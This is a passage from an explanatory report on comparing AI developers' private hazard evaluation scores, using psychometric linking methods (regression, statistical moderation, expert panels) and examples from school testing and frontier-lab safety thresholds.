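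They randomly chose about 60% of the models with both results, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the remaining 40% to check it. The line had an R² of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variance in the log horizons. By Dorans's index that is a 61% reduction in uncertainty. With C for capability, the formula is:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

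GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, gets a predicted horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5, at 2.65, gets about 3 hours.

Most single benchmarks predicted less well than the combined scale. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues point out that very high values are much easier to get from so few. They couldn't do the analysis for 20 of the 38 benchmarks, because fewer than five models had results on both the benchmark and METR's tasks. The other 18 had a median R² of 0.62, which corresponds to a 38% reduction in uncertainty.

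SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so it predicted worse than assigning every model the average horizon. This is surprising because the benchmark tests real programming work, and METR's tasks also involve a good deal of software. The result may be due to the small sample, but it is a warning against choosing a predictor because its tasks look similar.

The R² of 0.85 comes from a group of models that range from very weak to very strong, so it is weak evidence of how well the line separates models of similar capability. Across the 0.2 units of capability that covered the ten strongest models, the predicted horizon only about doubles, and the errors could easily be larger than that. If the natural logarithms of the horizons had a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% range around GPT-5's prediction of 3 hours would run from about 1 hour to more than 9. A line with errors of that size can separate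 one generation of models from another, but it can't reliably rank the leading models.

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated a frontier capability of about 4.4 for October 2028 and used the line to convert it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That capability is 1.75 units above GPT-5's, a larger gap than the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The forecast therefore depends on the line staying straight well beyond the range of the models used to fit it.

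Evaluators could try the same method to predict results on cyber ranges, the simulated networks where an AI model attempts a long attack. But a model may succeed only occasionally, as Kimi K3 did when it completed one of its ten attacks on the simulated company network. A regression that predicts the average number of steps completed describes a typical run, while a capability threshold may depend on the best one. It would be better to predict the chance of completing the attack, which requires data from many attempts by many models.

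### Why few models have paired scores

Developers keep their hazard suites private. Companies also withdraw old models, so a developer may be unable to run a new suite on the models that took the old one.

The number of pairs also grows quickly as tests are added. The National Academies calculated that linking 15 state tests would require more than 100 comparisons, each with its own data. Regression would need 210 formulas, because each pair requires one in each direction. In 1996 California planned to let school districts choose their own tests and then put the results on one scale. Publishers and others submitted more than 40 tests, and the state abandoned the plan and picked a single test for all its schools.

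The choice of which models to test on both X and Y can also distort the correlation. Suppose evaluators run X, the expensive suite, only on models that scored above average on Y. If the scores follow bell curves, the regression line and the residual standard deviation of 9 points stay the same, but the correlation among the tested models falls from 0.8 to about 0.63. Dorans's index falls from 40% to 22%, even though predictions for B's model are as accurate as before. Adding very weak models raises the correlation and makes a link look better than it is. For a decision about one model, the residual standard deviation in points is more informative than the correlation.

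### When training changes

Training on tasks like those in Y would make a regression line out of date, as it would any other link. Suppose B's models gained 15 points on Y this way without getting better at X. A new model with 80% on Y would then be comparable to an older one with 65%. Its expected score on X would be 49% and its chance of reaching the threshold about 11%, but the old formula would still give 58% and 41%. Training aimed at the skills in X would cause the opposite error, which would be more dangerous because the formula would make capable models look safe.

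Teaching to the test has the same effect in schools, so the National Academies concluded that any valid link would have to be re-estimated regularly. This cast doubt on whether linking would save money.

For A and B this means running both suites on some models from every generation. With only a few models, the analyst can detect only a large change. Even if the old line were exact, the average miss across four new models would have a standard error of 4.5 points, so the line would have to be off by about 9 points before the analyst could be fairly sure it had changed. Waiting for more models would let the analyst detect smaller changes, but by then developers may have changed their training again.

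### Groups and single models

Individual prediction errors partly cancel when predictions are averaged over a group. The residual standard deviation is 9 points for one model but 1.8 points for the average of 25 models, if their errors are independent. *Projecting to the NAEP Scale* (Williams, Billeaud and colleagues, 1995) used group-level regression to predict NAEP results from North Carolina's state tests and estimate averages for its school districts. The projected averages varied about as much among districts as the real NAEP averages had varied among states in 1992.

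Errors that a whole group shares do not cancel when its scores are averaged. The 1991 NAEP mathematics test had both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. In a study cited by the National Academies, the states ranked differently on the two formats, even though each state's result was an average over many students. Similarly, 25 models from a company that trains heavily on code might all do better on Y than on X. The prediction of their average score would then be off by as much as a single model's typical bias.

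Regression predictions also vary less than real scores, so counting the predictions above a threshold gives the wrong number of models, as it does with shrunken ability estimates. To get the right number, the analyst has to add up each model's chance of reaching the threshold. For example, if a hundred models each scored 80% on Y, their predictions would all be below A's threshold, but about 41 of the models would reach it.

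But A has to decide about one model at a time, and can't tell whether B's model would pass from knowing that 41 out of 100 such models would.

### What a projection allows

B could claim that models like the reference models average about 58% on X when they score 80% on Y, and that about 95% of them score between 40% and 76%. It should name the reference models and the date of the data, since the claim can be wrong for a new model if the reference models are unlike it or the data are old. B can't report 58% as its model's score on X or cite the prediction as proof that the model is below A's threshold.

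A could use the projection to decide which models to test on X. If it skipped the test only when a model had less than a 5% chance of reaching 60% on X, it would have to test every model that scored above about 59% on Y. That would be a third of the models in a group like the reference models, but probably almost every new frontier model. The projection would therefore save A from testing most weak models but very few strong ones.

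## Statistical moderation, which matches ranks in a reference group

Developer A may only want to know which score on X is as high, among the reference models, as B's 80% on Y, rather than get a prediction with a range of 36 points. In statistical moderation, the analyst finds that score by calling two scores comparable when the same share of a reference group reaches them.

Statistical moderation uses the same arithmetic as linear or equipercentile equating. If the reference models' scores follow bell curves, about 7% of the models reach 80% on Y and about 7% reach 62.5% on X, so the two scores match. But X and Y don't share a blueprint, so the 62.5% only describes where B's model stands among these particular reference models.

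### Verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT

The SAT's makers had to report scores for two different abilities, verbal and mathematical. In Mislevy's account, they set both scales using the scores of the 10,654 students who took the tests in 1941. Holland says that only the verbal scale dates from April 1941 and that the makers linked the mathematics scale to it in 1942. Either way, a student with a higher score in mathematics than in verbal could conclude that she had done better in mathematics relative to the students of that time, but she could not use her mathematics score as a measure of her verbal ability.

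These comparisons become less accurate as the test-takers change. The College Board replaced the 1941 group with students tested in 1990 and reset both scales so that scores on each had the same distribution in the new group. Holland expects the new scales to go out of date too, as later students become less like those of 1990.

### A moderator test that everyone takes

The SAT example is simple because the same students can take both tests. Often they can't, as when one test is in French and some students never learned French. Students who choose physics may also be stronger on average than those who choose another subject, which would make a top-tenth score harder to reach in physics. Analysts try to correct for this with a moderator test that every student takes.

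Holland describes two ways to use the moderator. An analyst can match each subject test to the moderator separately, which puts physics and French scores on the moderator's scale. Or she can estimate how one imaginary population would have done in every subject and match ranks in that population. The SAT's subject tests used the second method, with SAT verbal and mathematics scores as the moderators. As with an anchor, the analyst has to assume that students who never took physics would have shown the same relation between physics and SAT scores as those who did.

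Mislevy showed how little the procedure requires by matching batting averages in baseball to goals scored in hockey, using the time each player takes to run a mile as the moderator. An analyst matches batting averages to running times among baseball players, and running times to goals among hockey players. The resulting table lists the number of goals "comparable" to each batting average. But running speed has little to do with hitting a ball, and a different moderator, such as a test of grip strength, could produce a very different table.

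*Comparability Across Assessments* (Burton and Linn, 1994) reviews how examiners in England adjusted the marks that teachers gave their own pupils. The reasoning was that teachers are better at ranking pupils they have taught for a long time, while an external exam is better at comparing one school with another. In the method called mapping, the pupil whom the teacher ranked first gets the class's highest mark on the external exam, the second pupil gets the second-highest, and so on.

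Suppose a teacher gives three pupils marks of 90, 80 and 70, and the same pupils score 55, 75 and 65, respectively, on the exam. Moderation keeps the teacher's order, so their adjusted marks are 75, 65 and 55. But the first pupil gets the exam score that the second pupil earned, and each pupil's result depends on how the others did.

The exam has to measure much the same skills as the teacher's assessment. Burton and Linn cite two English guides that describe correlations below 0.50 or 0.60 as probably too low. But if the two assessments matched too closely, there would be little point in having both. An objective test is easy to mark consistently, but may be less like the essays or practical work the teacher assessed. In a small class, one odd result can change everybody's marks.

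Some examiners therefore adjusted a class's marks only if the average of the teacher's marks was too far from the class's exam average. If they moved the marks just inside the permitted gap, a generous teacher's pupils kept part of their advantage. If they moved them all the way to the exam average, a class barely outside the limit lost a good deal while a class barely inside lost nothing.

AI developers could use a public benchmark as the moderator. Developer A would run its models on private suite X, developer B would run its models on private suite Y, and both would run the benchmark. Each private suite would determine only the order of a developer's models, and the benchmark would determine how high their scores were. Training hard for the benchmark would therefore raise the models' moderated hazard scores without making them more dangerous, while neglecting it would make the models look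 safer.

### The ACT–SAT tables

The best-known use of rank matching is the table, which psychometricians call a concordance, that American colleges use to compare applicants who took the ACT with those who took the SAT. This is a favourable case because the two tests have similar content, length, reliability and purpose. Even so, Moses notes that the psychometricians William Angoff and E. F. Lindquist argued against such tables in the 1960s, partly because they expected people to misuse them.

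The current tables come from a joint study by the two testing organizations. According to ACT (2018), the study used scores from nearly 600,000 students who finished secondary school in 2017 and had taken both tests. The analysts matched percentiles and weighted the data to make the group more like the students who take each test, most of whom take only one. An SAT total of 1400, for example, corresponds to an ACT composite score of 31.

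ACT states on the page with the tables that they "do not equate scores". The page doesn't give the correlation between the tests, which readers would need to judge how far a student's real score might be from the converted one. Moses reports that analysts decide which scores should have a concordance partly by looking at correlations. In 1999 Dorans published concordances for some pairs of ACT and SAT scores and only predictions for others.

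College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* tells users to interpret a converted score as the score with the same rank among students who took both tests at about the same time. It says the score is not a perfect prediction and should not be the only basis for a decision. It also tells users not to convert averages. Doing so can give the wrong result because the conversion is not linear. In the mathematics table, for example, ACT scores of 14 and 22 convert to SAT scores of 360 and 540, which average 450. The two ACT scores average 18, which converts to 500, so converting the average gives a result 50 points too high.

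An earlier table led to a public dispute about the reference group. After redesigning the SAT in 2016, the College Board published its own concordance, based on students who took the new test that March. Roorda (2016), then ACT's chief executive, objected that students who volunteer for the first sitting of a redesigned test are probably unusual, and that students who test in spring are less likely to be in their final year than those who test in autumn. He wanted at least a full year of data. ACT had a commercial interest in the argument, but the objection was sound, and joint tables replaced the College Board's two years later. Compass, a test-preparation company, found that the conversions had changed by different amounts and in different directions at different points on the scale.

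A fixed reference group also becomes outdated. ACT does not update the tables every year, and the SAT has since moved from paper to computers. College Board's *Concordance* page lists separate studies that link the digital test to the paper one. A college that converts a digital SAT score with the 2018 table therefore relies on two links.

The table for women differs from the table for men. Holland reports an argument that large groups should have separate tables when the difference is substantial, because a shared table would put one group at a disadvantage. He adds that separate tables may be impractical, partly because people would think them unfair. People probably wouldn't object on those grounds to separate tables for different AI companies' models, but there would be too few models to estimate them.

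### A newer set of reference models

Suppose A and B repeat their study with a group of newer models. These average 46% on X, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and 68% on Y, with a standard deviation of 16. The linear formula now converts the 80% of B's model like this:

46 + (12/16) × (80 − 68) = 55

With the first group the answer was 62.5%. The same model, with the same 80% on the suite, is therefore above A's threshold of 60% when the first group is used and below it when the other is used, although both calculations are correct.

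The change arises because the newer models score 18 points higher than the older ones on Y but only 6 points higher on X. In the old table, an 18-point gain on Y corresponds to a 13.5-point gain on X. Developers may have trained on tasks like those in Y, or the skills in X may be harder to improve. If the newer group also had thirty models and a correlation of 0.8, the 7.5-point difference between the two converted scores would be about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

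An analyst could also mix the two groups. The table gives the results for several mixtures.

| Reference models | 80% on Y converts to | A's threshold on X converts to |
|---|---|---|
| All older | 62.5% | 77% on Y |
| Four-fifths older, one-fifth newer | 60% | 80% on Y |
| Half and half | 57% | 84% on Y |
| All newer | 55% | 87% on Y |

B's model reaches the threshold only if at least about four-fifths of the reference models are old. B could therefore avoid the stronger safeguards by arguing for a more up-to-date group, which would sound reasonable. In a group of thirty, B's model would reach the threshold if six of the models were newer, but not if seven were.

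### The rules of the game

Mislevy concluded that statistical moderation fixes "the rules of the game" and is not inference. A sports league can decide how many points a win is worth. The decision may be fair or unfair, and teams will adapt to it, but no measurement could show that it is true. Similarly, a school system can declare that a result in the top tenth in French counts as much as one in the top tenth in physics, and it may need such a rule to award places. The data do not show that the two results represent equal learning, and it is hard to say what equal learning in different subjects would mean.

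In 2010 Paul Newton replied that such a link can be meaningful if the analyst names a construct that both tests measure, even a very broad one. French and physics have little content in common, but results in both depend partly on general aptitude. Matched scores could then support the claim that two students have about the same general aptitude. Because that claim can be true or false, moderation would be an inference, though a weak one. In *Linking Through Improved Design, Not Redefinition*, Walker (2010) preferred improving the design of the tests to changing the definition of a link.

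Newton's argument seems right, though incomplete. It would improve many comparisons of AI models, because anyone making one would have to say what the models are being compared on. X and Y both depend to some degree on general capability, so B could say that a model with 80% on Y has about the same general capability as older models with 62.5% on X. Results on other benchmarks could confirm or contradict this.

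But A's policy concerns one dangerous capability, represented by the threshold of 60% on X, and a claim about general capability doesn't show whether a model has reached that threshold. The data in the example also fit poorly with Newton's interpretation. If general capability explained both sets of scores and the suites responded to it steadily, the old table should still have worked for the newer models. Those models gained much more on Y, which suggests that something narrower improved.

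Mislevy thought moderation could be used despite its weakness, but he required a sensitivity study. The analyst repeats the link with equally defensible alternatives for choices such as the reference group, the matching formula and any moderator test, and reports how much the results change. The table of mixtures is a small study of this kind. A fuller one would drop each company's models in turn, compare linear with equipercentile matching, and replace the moderator with another plausible benchmark.

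Such a study separates the conclusions that depend on an arbitrary choice from those that don't. It can't find the correct link, because there isn't one. For B's model, the two groups give converted scores of 55% and 62.5%, which lead to different verdicts, so A has no good reason to publish one. If the model had scored 95% on Y, the two groups would have given about 74% and 66%, and A could at least say that both put the model on the same side of the threshold.

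### Leaderboards and relative grades

Many comparisons of AI models work by rank, though they aren't called moderation. A leaderboard may place a model in the top 10% on both a cyber benchmark and a biology benchmark. As with the SAT's two scales, this shows only that the model stands equally high among the listed models in both subjects, though readers can easily take it to mean that the model is equally advanced in both. If every listed model is weak in biology, a model in the top 10% may be harmless there, while a top 10% rank in cyber may be alarming.

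Some organizations compare AI systems with a reference system instead of ranking them in a group. AILuminate, a benchmark from the MLCommons consortium, measures how often AI systems give unsafe responses, and most of its grades depend on how a system's rate compares with the reference system's. AILuminate measures behaviour, so its grades are not hazard results, but relative grading has the same effects in either case.

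Suppose a system gets a high grade if its rate of unsafe responses is less than half the reference's. A system with a rate of 2% gets the grade if the reference's rate is 5%, but not if it is 3%. Equal grades for two hazards can also reflect different levels of risk. If the reference gives unsafe responses to 10% of requests about hacking and 2% of requests about biological weapons, a system with rates of 4% and 0.8% would get the high grade for both.

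Few people know whether an unsafe rate of 2% on some set of prompts is good, so a relative grade helps by comparing the system with a familiar one. The grade also changes less than a raw percentage if the prompts become harder, provided that the organizer reruns the reference system and the harder prompts affect both systems in proportion. But the grade does not show whether a system is safe enough, which requires a judgement about harm.

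The College Board kept its 1941 reference group for half a century, but a reference set of AI models can become outdated within months. If an organizer replaces the set regularly, the ranks will hide progress. B's model, with 80% on Y, is at about the 93rd percentile of the older group but the 77th of the newer one, although its abilities have not changed. A safety rule based on rank would shift in the same way. If B required stronger safeguards at the 90th percentile of the reference models on Y, its threshold would rise from about 76% to about 89% when the newer group replaced the older. With repeated replacements, models could become steadily more dangerous without more of them reaching the threshold.

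Keeping the old group avoids this drift, but its ranks eventually stop distinguishing new models. An average model of the newer generation is already at about the 82nd percentile of the older group, and after another generation or two nearly every new model would be at the top. Keeping the old group is still better for a hazard threshold, because the harm a given capability could do doesn't shrink when more models have it. An organizer that has to change the group can grade the same models against both groups for a while and publish both results, so that readers see how much of any change came from the new group.

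Developers who choose their own reference models can improve their results without changing the model being tested. A relative safety grade looks better when the reference group includes less safe systems, and a high hazard score looks less remarkable when the group includes very capable ones. Publishing the list of reference models makes this easier to detect, though outsiders may not be able to rerun the comparison if some of the models are private. It would be safer for an outside body to set the list before anyone sees the new model's results. ACT and the College Board, which are competitors, did something like this in 2018 when they produced one table together and told users to rely on no other.

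### A claim about rank

B can say that its model's 80% on Y ranks as high among the older reference models as 62.5% on X. It should list those models, the date of the data and the correlation of 0.8, and add that a newer group gives a matching score of 55%. It cannot say that its model would score 62.5% on X, because regression on the same data predicts 58%. The match also does not show that the model is as dangerous as one that scored 62.5% on X.

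A can still use ranks in a rule if it sets the rule in advance and defends it as a policy. For example, A might require a test on X for any model in the top quarter of the reference group on Y. The cut-off on Y would be about 63% with the older models as the reference group and 79% with the newer ones. B's model scored above both, so the rule would require the test on X whichever group A had chosen.

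## Social moderation, in which experts decide which levels are equal

If no models had taken both suites and no moderator test connected them, A and B could still use social moderation by asking experts to compare what models had done on each suite. The result would depend heavily on which experts they asked and how they asked them.

### Rating work and matching levels

One way judges can help link scores is by rating different pieces of work against one described scale. For example, one pupil writes about a novel and another about an experiment, and judges mark both essays from 1 to 5 for how well the writer supports claims with evidence. Mislevy treated this as a case of calibration, because the scale describes one construct and both essays provide evidence of it. Judges can make mistakes, which an organizer can look for by asking other judges to mark the same essay against the same description.

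In social moderation, judges declare that a level on one test equals a level on another, even if the tests measure different things. In the decathlon, for example, a table converts each time, height or distance into points. Under the tables that athletics officials adopted in 1985, running 100 metres in about 10.4 seconds earns roughly 1,000 points, and so does a long jump of 7.76 metres. Officials can study how often athletes reach each mark, but they still have to decide which sprint time equals which long jump.

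Jim Bausch won the decathlon at the 1932 Olympics under the scoring tables of the time. The 1985 tables would have placed Akilles Järvinen ahead of him for the same performances.

The example gives A and B a good reason to agree on a match between X and Y before they test a new model. If they wait until they have the model's score, both will know which match would trigger stronger safeguards.

### How a panel would match X and Y

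Suppose X and Y both test hacking, and A and B hire an outside organizer to find the score on X that equals 80% on Y. She first has to write down what the judges should compare. "Cyber capability" is too vague, but she could ask how much of an attack on a company network a model can carry out without help, and describe what models at each level can and can't do.

She then chooses judges who between them know all the main skills in both suites. If they all specialised in finding software flaws, they might give too much weight to the tasks they know best. The judges first practise on a few shared samples, as examiners in England did in trial marking sessions.

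The samples are transcripts of models at work. For Y, the organizer needs transcripts from models that scored about 80%, with roughly two failures for every eight successes. For X, she needs one set from models that scored 45%, another from models that scored 50%, and so on up to 75%. She should choose the transcripts herself or draw them at random, because a developer could pick ones that make its model look weak. She should not use only models that do equally well on every kind of task, even though these are easier to judge. English examiners were tempted to choose pupils with similarly even performance, and Burton and Linn report that such pupils are unlikely to be representative.

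The organizer also removes the names of the models and developers, and doesn't tell the judges that A's threshold is 60%. A judge who knows the threshold may choose a score above or below it because of the consequences.

Each judge then decides alone which X set shows the same level of skill as the Y transcripts, and writes down the reasons. Afterwards the judges see one another's answers, discuss them and judge again. Discussion can correct errors, such as when a judge missed that a model had received a hint. Judges can also come to agree because a senior person spoke first, so the organizer should publish the answers from both before and after the discussion.

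She also needs a measure of agreement. For matched scores, the standard deviation of the judges' answers is enough. For yes-or-no judgements, the plain percentage of agreement can mislead, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges sort 20 transcripts into dangerous and not dangerous, and agree on 16 of them. If each judge calls ten transcripts dangerous, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each calls only two dangerous, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. In the second case, the judges never agreed that a transcript was dangerous, but they could still report 80% agreement.

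Finally, the organizer repeats the exercise with a new panel. Members of one panel influence one another during the discussion, so their final agreement is weak evidence that other experts would reach the same answer.

### Two panels and one threshold

Six judges match 80% on Y to levels on X between 50% and 75%. A second panel of six gives lower answers.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
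| Matching scores on X | 50, 55, 60, 60, 70, 75 | 45, 50, 55, 55, 60, 65 |
| Median | 60% | 55% |
| Mean | 61.7% | 55% |
| Standard deviation | 9.3 points | 7.1 points |
| Judges who chose 60% or more | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

B's new model exactly reaches A's threshold of 60% if we use the first panel's median, but falls short if we use the second panel's. The panels' means differ by 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the gap may be due only to which experts were on each panel. With the panels combined, the median is 57.5%, and exactly half of the twelve judges chose 60% or more.

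The first panel's verdict is also fragile. If one of the judges who said 60% had said 55%, the median would have been 57.5%. The choice of average can matter too. If the judge who said 75% had said 95%, the median would have stayed at 60% but the mean would have risen to 65%. The organizer should therefore choose which average to use before she sees any answers.

With this much disagreement, it would take about 17 judges to bring the standard error of the mean down to 2 points. But a larger panel would not remove an error that most judges share. If experts tend to be impressed by transcripts full of confident technical language, and B's models write that way, both panels will rate B's models too highly.

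### Teachers and exam boards

The Australian state of Victoria let teachers grade some of their own pupils' work for the school-leaving certificate. In a process Victoria called verification, teachers from other schools then reviewed samples to check that a grade meant the same thing everywhere. The reviewers rated work against a common scale, so they did not have to decide how one exam compared with another.

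When Burton and Linn wrote their review, nine boards set secondary school exams in England, and each school chose which board to use. In cross-moderation, examiners from each board graded pupils' work from the other boards' exams. They had trouble deciding whether to apply their own standards, their board's or those of the board that had set the exam. In earlier studies examiners had tended to be severe, possibly because the organizers had told them to apply their own board's standards. An examiner who does that may mark pupils down for lacking skills the other board never asked for.

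In 1983 S. Johnson and L. Cohen reported a study with three exam boards in physics, French and mathematics. They asked examiners to consider what the board that set the exam valued, and to apply their own sense of the grades consistently. The examiners showed no general tendency to be severe or lenient, and those from the same board disagreed about as much as those from different boards. Johnson and Cohen found differences between the boards' standards in physics and mathematics, and could estimate how reliable those results were. The French results were too inconsistent for any firm conclusion, probably because judging language work is more subjective, the boards weighted parts of the exam differently, and some evidence, such as the oral exam, was missing.

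AI hazard suites could have all three of the problems found in French. Judges may disagree about how much credit to give a partly successful attack, developers may weight skills differently, and a developer may withhold its most dangerous transcripts.

Workload would be another obstacle. Johnson and Cohen recommended that each examiner grade 40 to 50 scripts from each of four boards in three days, or 160 to 200 scripts. A transcript of an AI model attacking a network can be far longer than a pupil's exam script. If each transcript took two hours to read, a judge would need eight working weeks to read 160. An organizer would probably have to give judges summaries instead, and whoever wrote them would influence the verdict.

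Burton and Linn favour combining statistics with human judgment. In a study of English technical colleges, D. L. Nuttall and P. Armitage predicted each class's grades from a common test and other information, and flagged classes whose actual grades were too far from the prediction. They then asked college staff and moderators whether the grading standards were really out of line.

| Common test | Classes flagged | Confirmed | Not proven | Rejected |
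|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the subject | 9 of 69 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Broad | 19 of 182 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

Only 11 of the 28 flags were confirmed. Staff had some incentive to dismiss flags, but moderators who visited 25 of the colleges found a similar pattern and no unflagged problems. The statistics were therefore useful for choosing which cases to review, but a poor basis for judging them.

If some models had taken both suites, A and B could use the same approach. The projection from Y to X is typically off by 9 points, so they might send a model to a panel whenever its score on X was more than 18 points from the prediction. About one model in twenty would exceed that limit by chance. For other models sent to the panel, judges could look for a cause, such as a broken tool, leaked tasks or an unusual mix of skills.

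### UNESCO's policy linking

The United Nations wants to know what share of children in each country reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics, but countries use different tests. UNESCO's statistics institute and its partners developed a form of social moderation for this, called policy linking, and first piloted it in 2019. It relies on a framework that describes four levels of performance in each subject for each of the first nine grades.

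In each country, 15 to 20 teachers meet with curriculum and testing experts for five or six days. They check which questions on the national test fit the framework, match the questions to its descriptions and set a benchmark, which is the score that a child at the minimum level should reach. In one common method, each panellist decides which questions a child who barely meets the level would get right. If panellists choose an average of 18 questions out of 30, the benchmark is 18. If a panel in another country sets 26 out of 40 for the same description, the two scores count as equal.

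No panellist has to see both countries' tests. This could help A and B, because A could show X to one panel and B could show Y to another, with both panels using the same level descriptions. But if one panel were stricter, its strictness would look like a difference between the suites. Some experts would have to serve on both panels to detect this.

*Policy Linking*, a conference abstract about the method, stresses feedback between two rounds of ratings. After the first round, facilitators look for panellists whose ratings are poor or inconsistent and for questions on which the panel disagrees, then provide more information before the second. It also warns that careless handling of missing ratings can distort the measure of agreement. For example, if panellists skip the hardest questions, their measured agreement will probably be higher than if they had rated the whole test.

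The abstract's claim that a workshop reveals "true benchmarks" that educators don't know beforehand seems too strong. Panellists can be right or wrong about whether a typical child would answer a question. But someone has to choose what counts as the minimum level, and the wording of the description leaves room for different choices. A facilitator who treats unusual ratings as errors may also remove honest disagreement.

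The method has some protection against weak evidence, because the workshop counts only as training if too few questions fit the framework, the sample of pupils doesn't represent the country, or the test doesn't meet minimum quality standards. Governments may have an interest in the outcome, since a lower benchmark makes more children count as proficient. World Education Blog's *Linking data to get results* (2019) explains that officials in India make the final decision on benchmarks at national level after the workshop. The Psychometric Society's *SDG 4.1.1 Review Panel Terms of Reference* describes an outside check, in which a panel reviews the results and advises UNESCO's institute whether to accept them.

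### Described scales for AI

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. These are nine scales for human abilities such as language, vision and social interaction, each with five described levels. Experts use benchmark results and other evidence to place current AI on each scale. Within one scale, they are rating work against a description. Treating level 3 in language as equal to level 3 in vision is closer to decathlon scoring. None of the nine scales measures hacking or biological weapons work, so A and B could copy the format but would need their own descriptions.

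In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers, rather than their AI systems, against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what the companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do.

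The researchers acknowledge that the scores involve subjective judgement, but they published supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that outsiders can check them. A panel that matched X and Y could publish the same material for each judge, after removing dangerous details.

The study also found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, which makes it hard to match capability thresholds across their policies. Two experts can agree that two policies have similar wording and still disagree about which models would cross either threshold.

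### The wording of three developers' thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as they stood in July 2026 or shortly before. The table paraphrases the cyber and biological thresholds quoted in the paper.

| Developer | Cyber | Biology, lower level | Biology, upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats | Critical: enables experts to create highly dangerous new threats, or completes the whole process without people |
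| Google DeepMind | One level: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | One level: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Anthropic | None | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | CB-2: significantly helps more capable groups cause harm far beyond past catastrophes |

Four researchers judge that OpenAI's High cyber level and Google DeepMind's single cyber level describe roughly the same harm. This is social moderation, but they reached the judgment by reading the policies, without a panel, separate ratings or a measure of agreement. The judgment is plausible because both policies concern help with serious attacks. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out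 that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

They propose to connect such thresholds through expected harm. For each type of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 6% adds $200 million a year. If its developer restricts access and cuts the added harm to a tenth, the model adds $20 million. The restriction may put the model below a threshold based on harm, but it doesn't affect whether the model meets one based on capability.

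Anterola and colleagues estimate, as an illustration, that a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year. They start from $500 billion of cyber harm a year worldwide (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) and set many of the other inputs by their own judgement. An error in the worldwide figure would not affect the ratio between the harm estimates for two thresholds, because it multiplies both, but errors in the other inputs could. The $68 billion estimate is also for only one level of capability, so it doesn't test whether OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold begin at the same point.

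Anterola and colleagues found no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical cyber level at the other two companies. A panel that matches thresholds must therefore be able to answer "no equivalent." If judges had to pair every level, they might match Critical with Google DeepMind's only cyber level, and readers would wrongly conclude that the two levels call for similar safeguards.

The missing Anthropic threshold had practical effects in April 2026. In tests on "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step network attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

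They suggest a common minimum threshold based on this test instead of on wording. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once the lower confidence limit for a model's rate of complete attacks was above zero, with the harness, budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. They use the confidence limit so that one lucky run won't decide the outcome, but the limit they chose, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero after a single success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and an 87% chance in forty, so the number of attempts would affect how strict the threshold was.

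For biology, the lower thresholds of all three companies describe help for people without advanced expertise or large resources. But two careful judges could apply the same wording to the same model and reach opposite verdicts. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It added that, on a very literal reading of CB-2, many models already give significant help, though it did not think this reading matched the risk it had in mind.

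Anterola and colleagues could not set a common minimum threshold for biology. They found no test that covers the whole process from planning to release, still leaves room for stronger models to score higher, and has been independently validated. They also lacked expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages.

Aligning Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for automated AI research required making some vague words precise. Anthropic's threshold refers to faster progress "for several months". If that means three months, the threshold can match OpenAI's in how much extra progress it implies. Three is a reasonable choice, but another panel might have chosen six.

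### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Experts can also link each suite to a real-world outcome. Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2025. As Anterola and colleagues describe it, analysts define an attack, divide it into steps, estimate the risk without AI and choose benchmarks that indicate relevant capabilities. Experts then estimate how much a model with certain scores would change quantities such as the chance that each step succeeds. Finally, a computer combines the estimates many times, varying them within the experts' uncertainty, to produce a range for the total risk.

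The experts give their estimates in a Delphi study, in which they answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. If they decided that 80% on Y and 60% on X implied the same added risk, the two scores would be linked through that risk. The experts would not have to compare transcripts directly, but they would have to estimate how much added risk each score implies, which is much harder.

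Small disagreements about single steps can become large ones about a whole attack. If one expert gives each step of a five-step attack a 60% chance of success and another gives each step 80%, their estimates for the whole attack are 8% and 33%. When Anterola and colleagues varied two steps in one of their own chains within plausible ranges, the estimated chance of success went from about 5% to about 12%.

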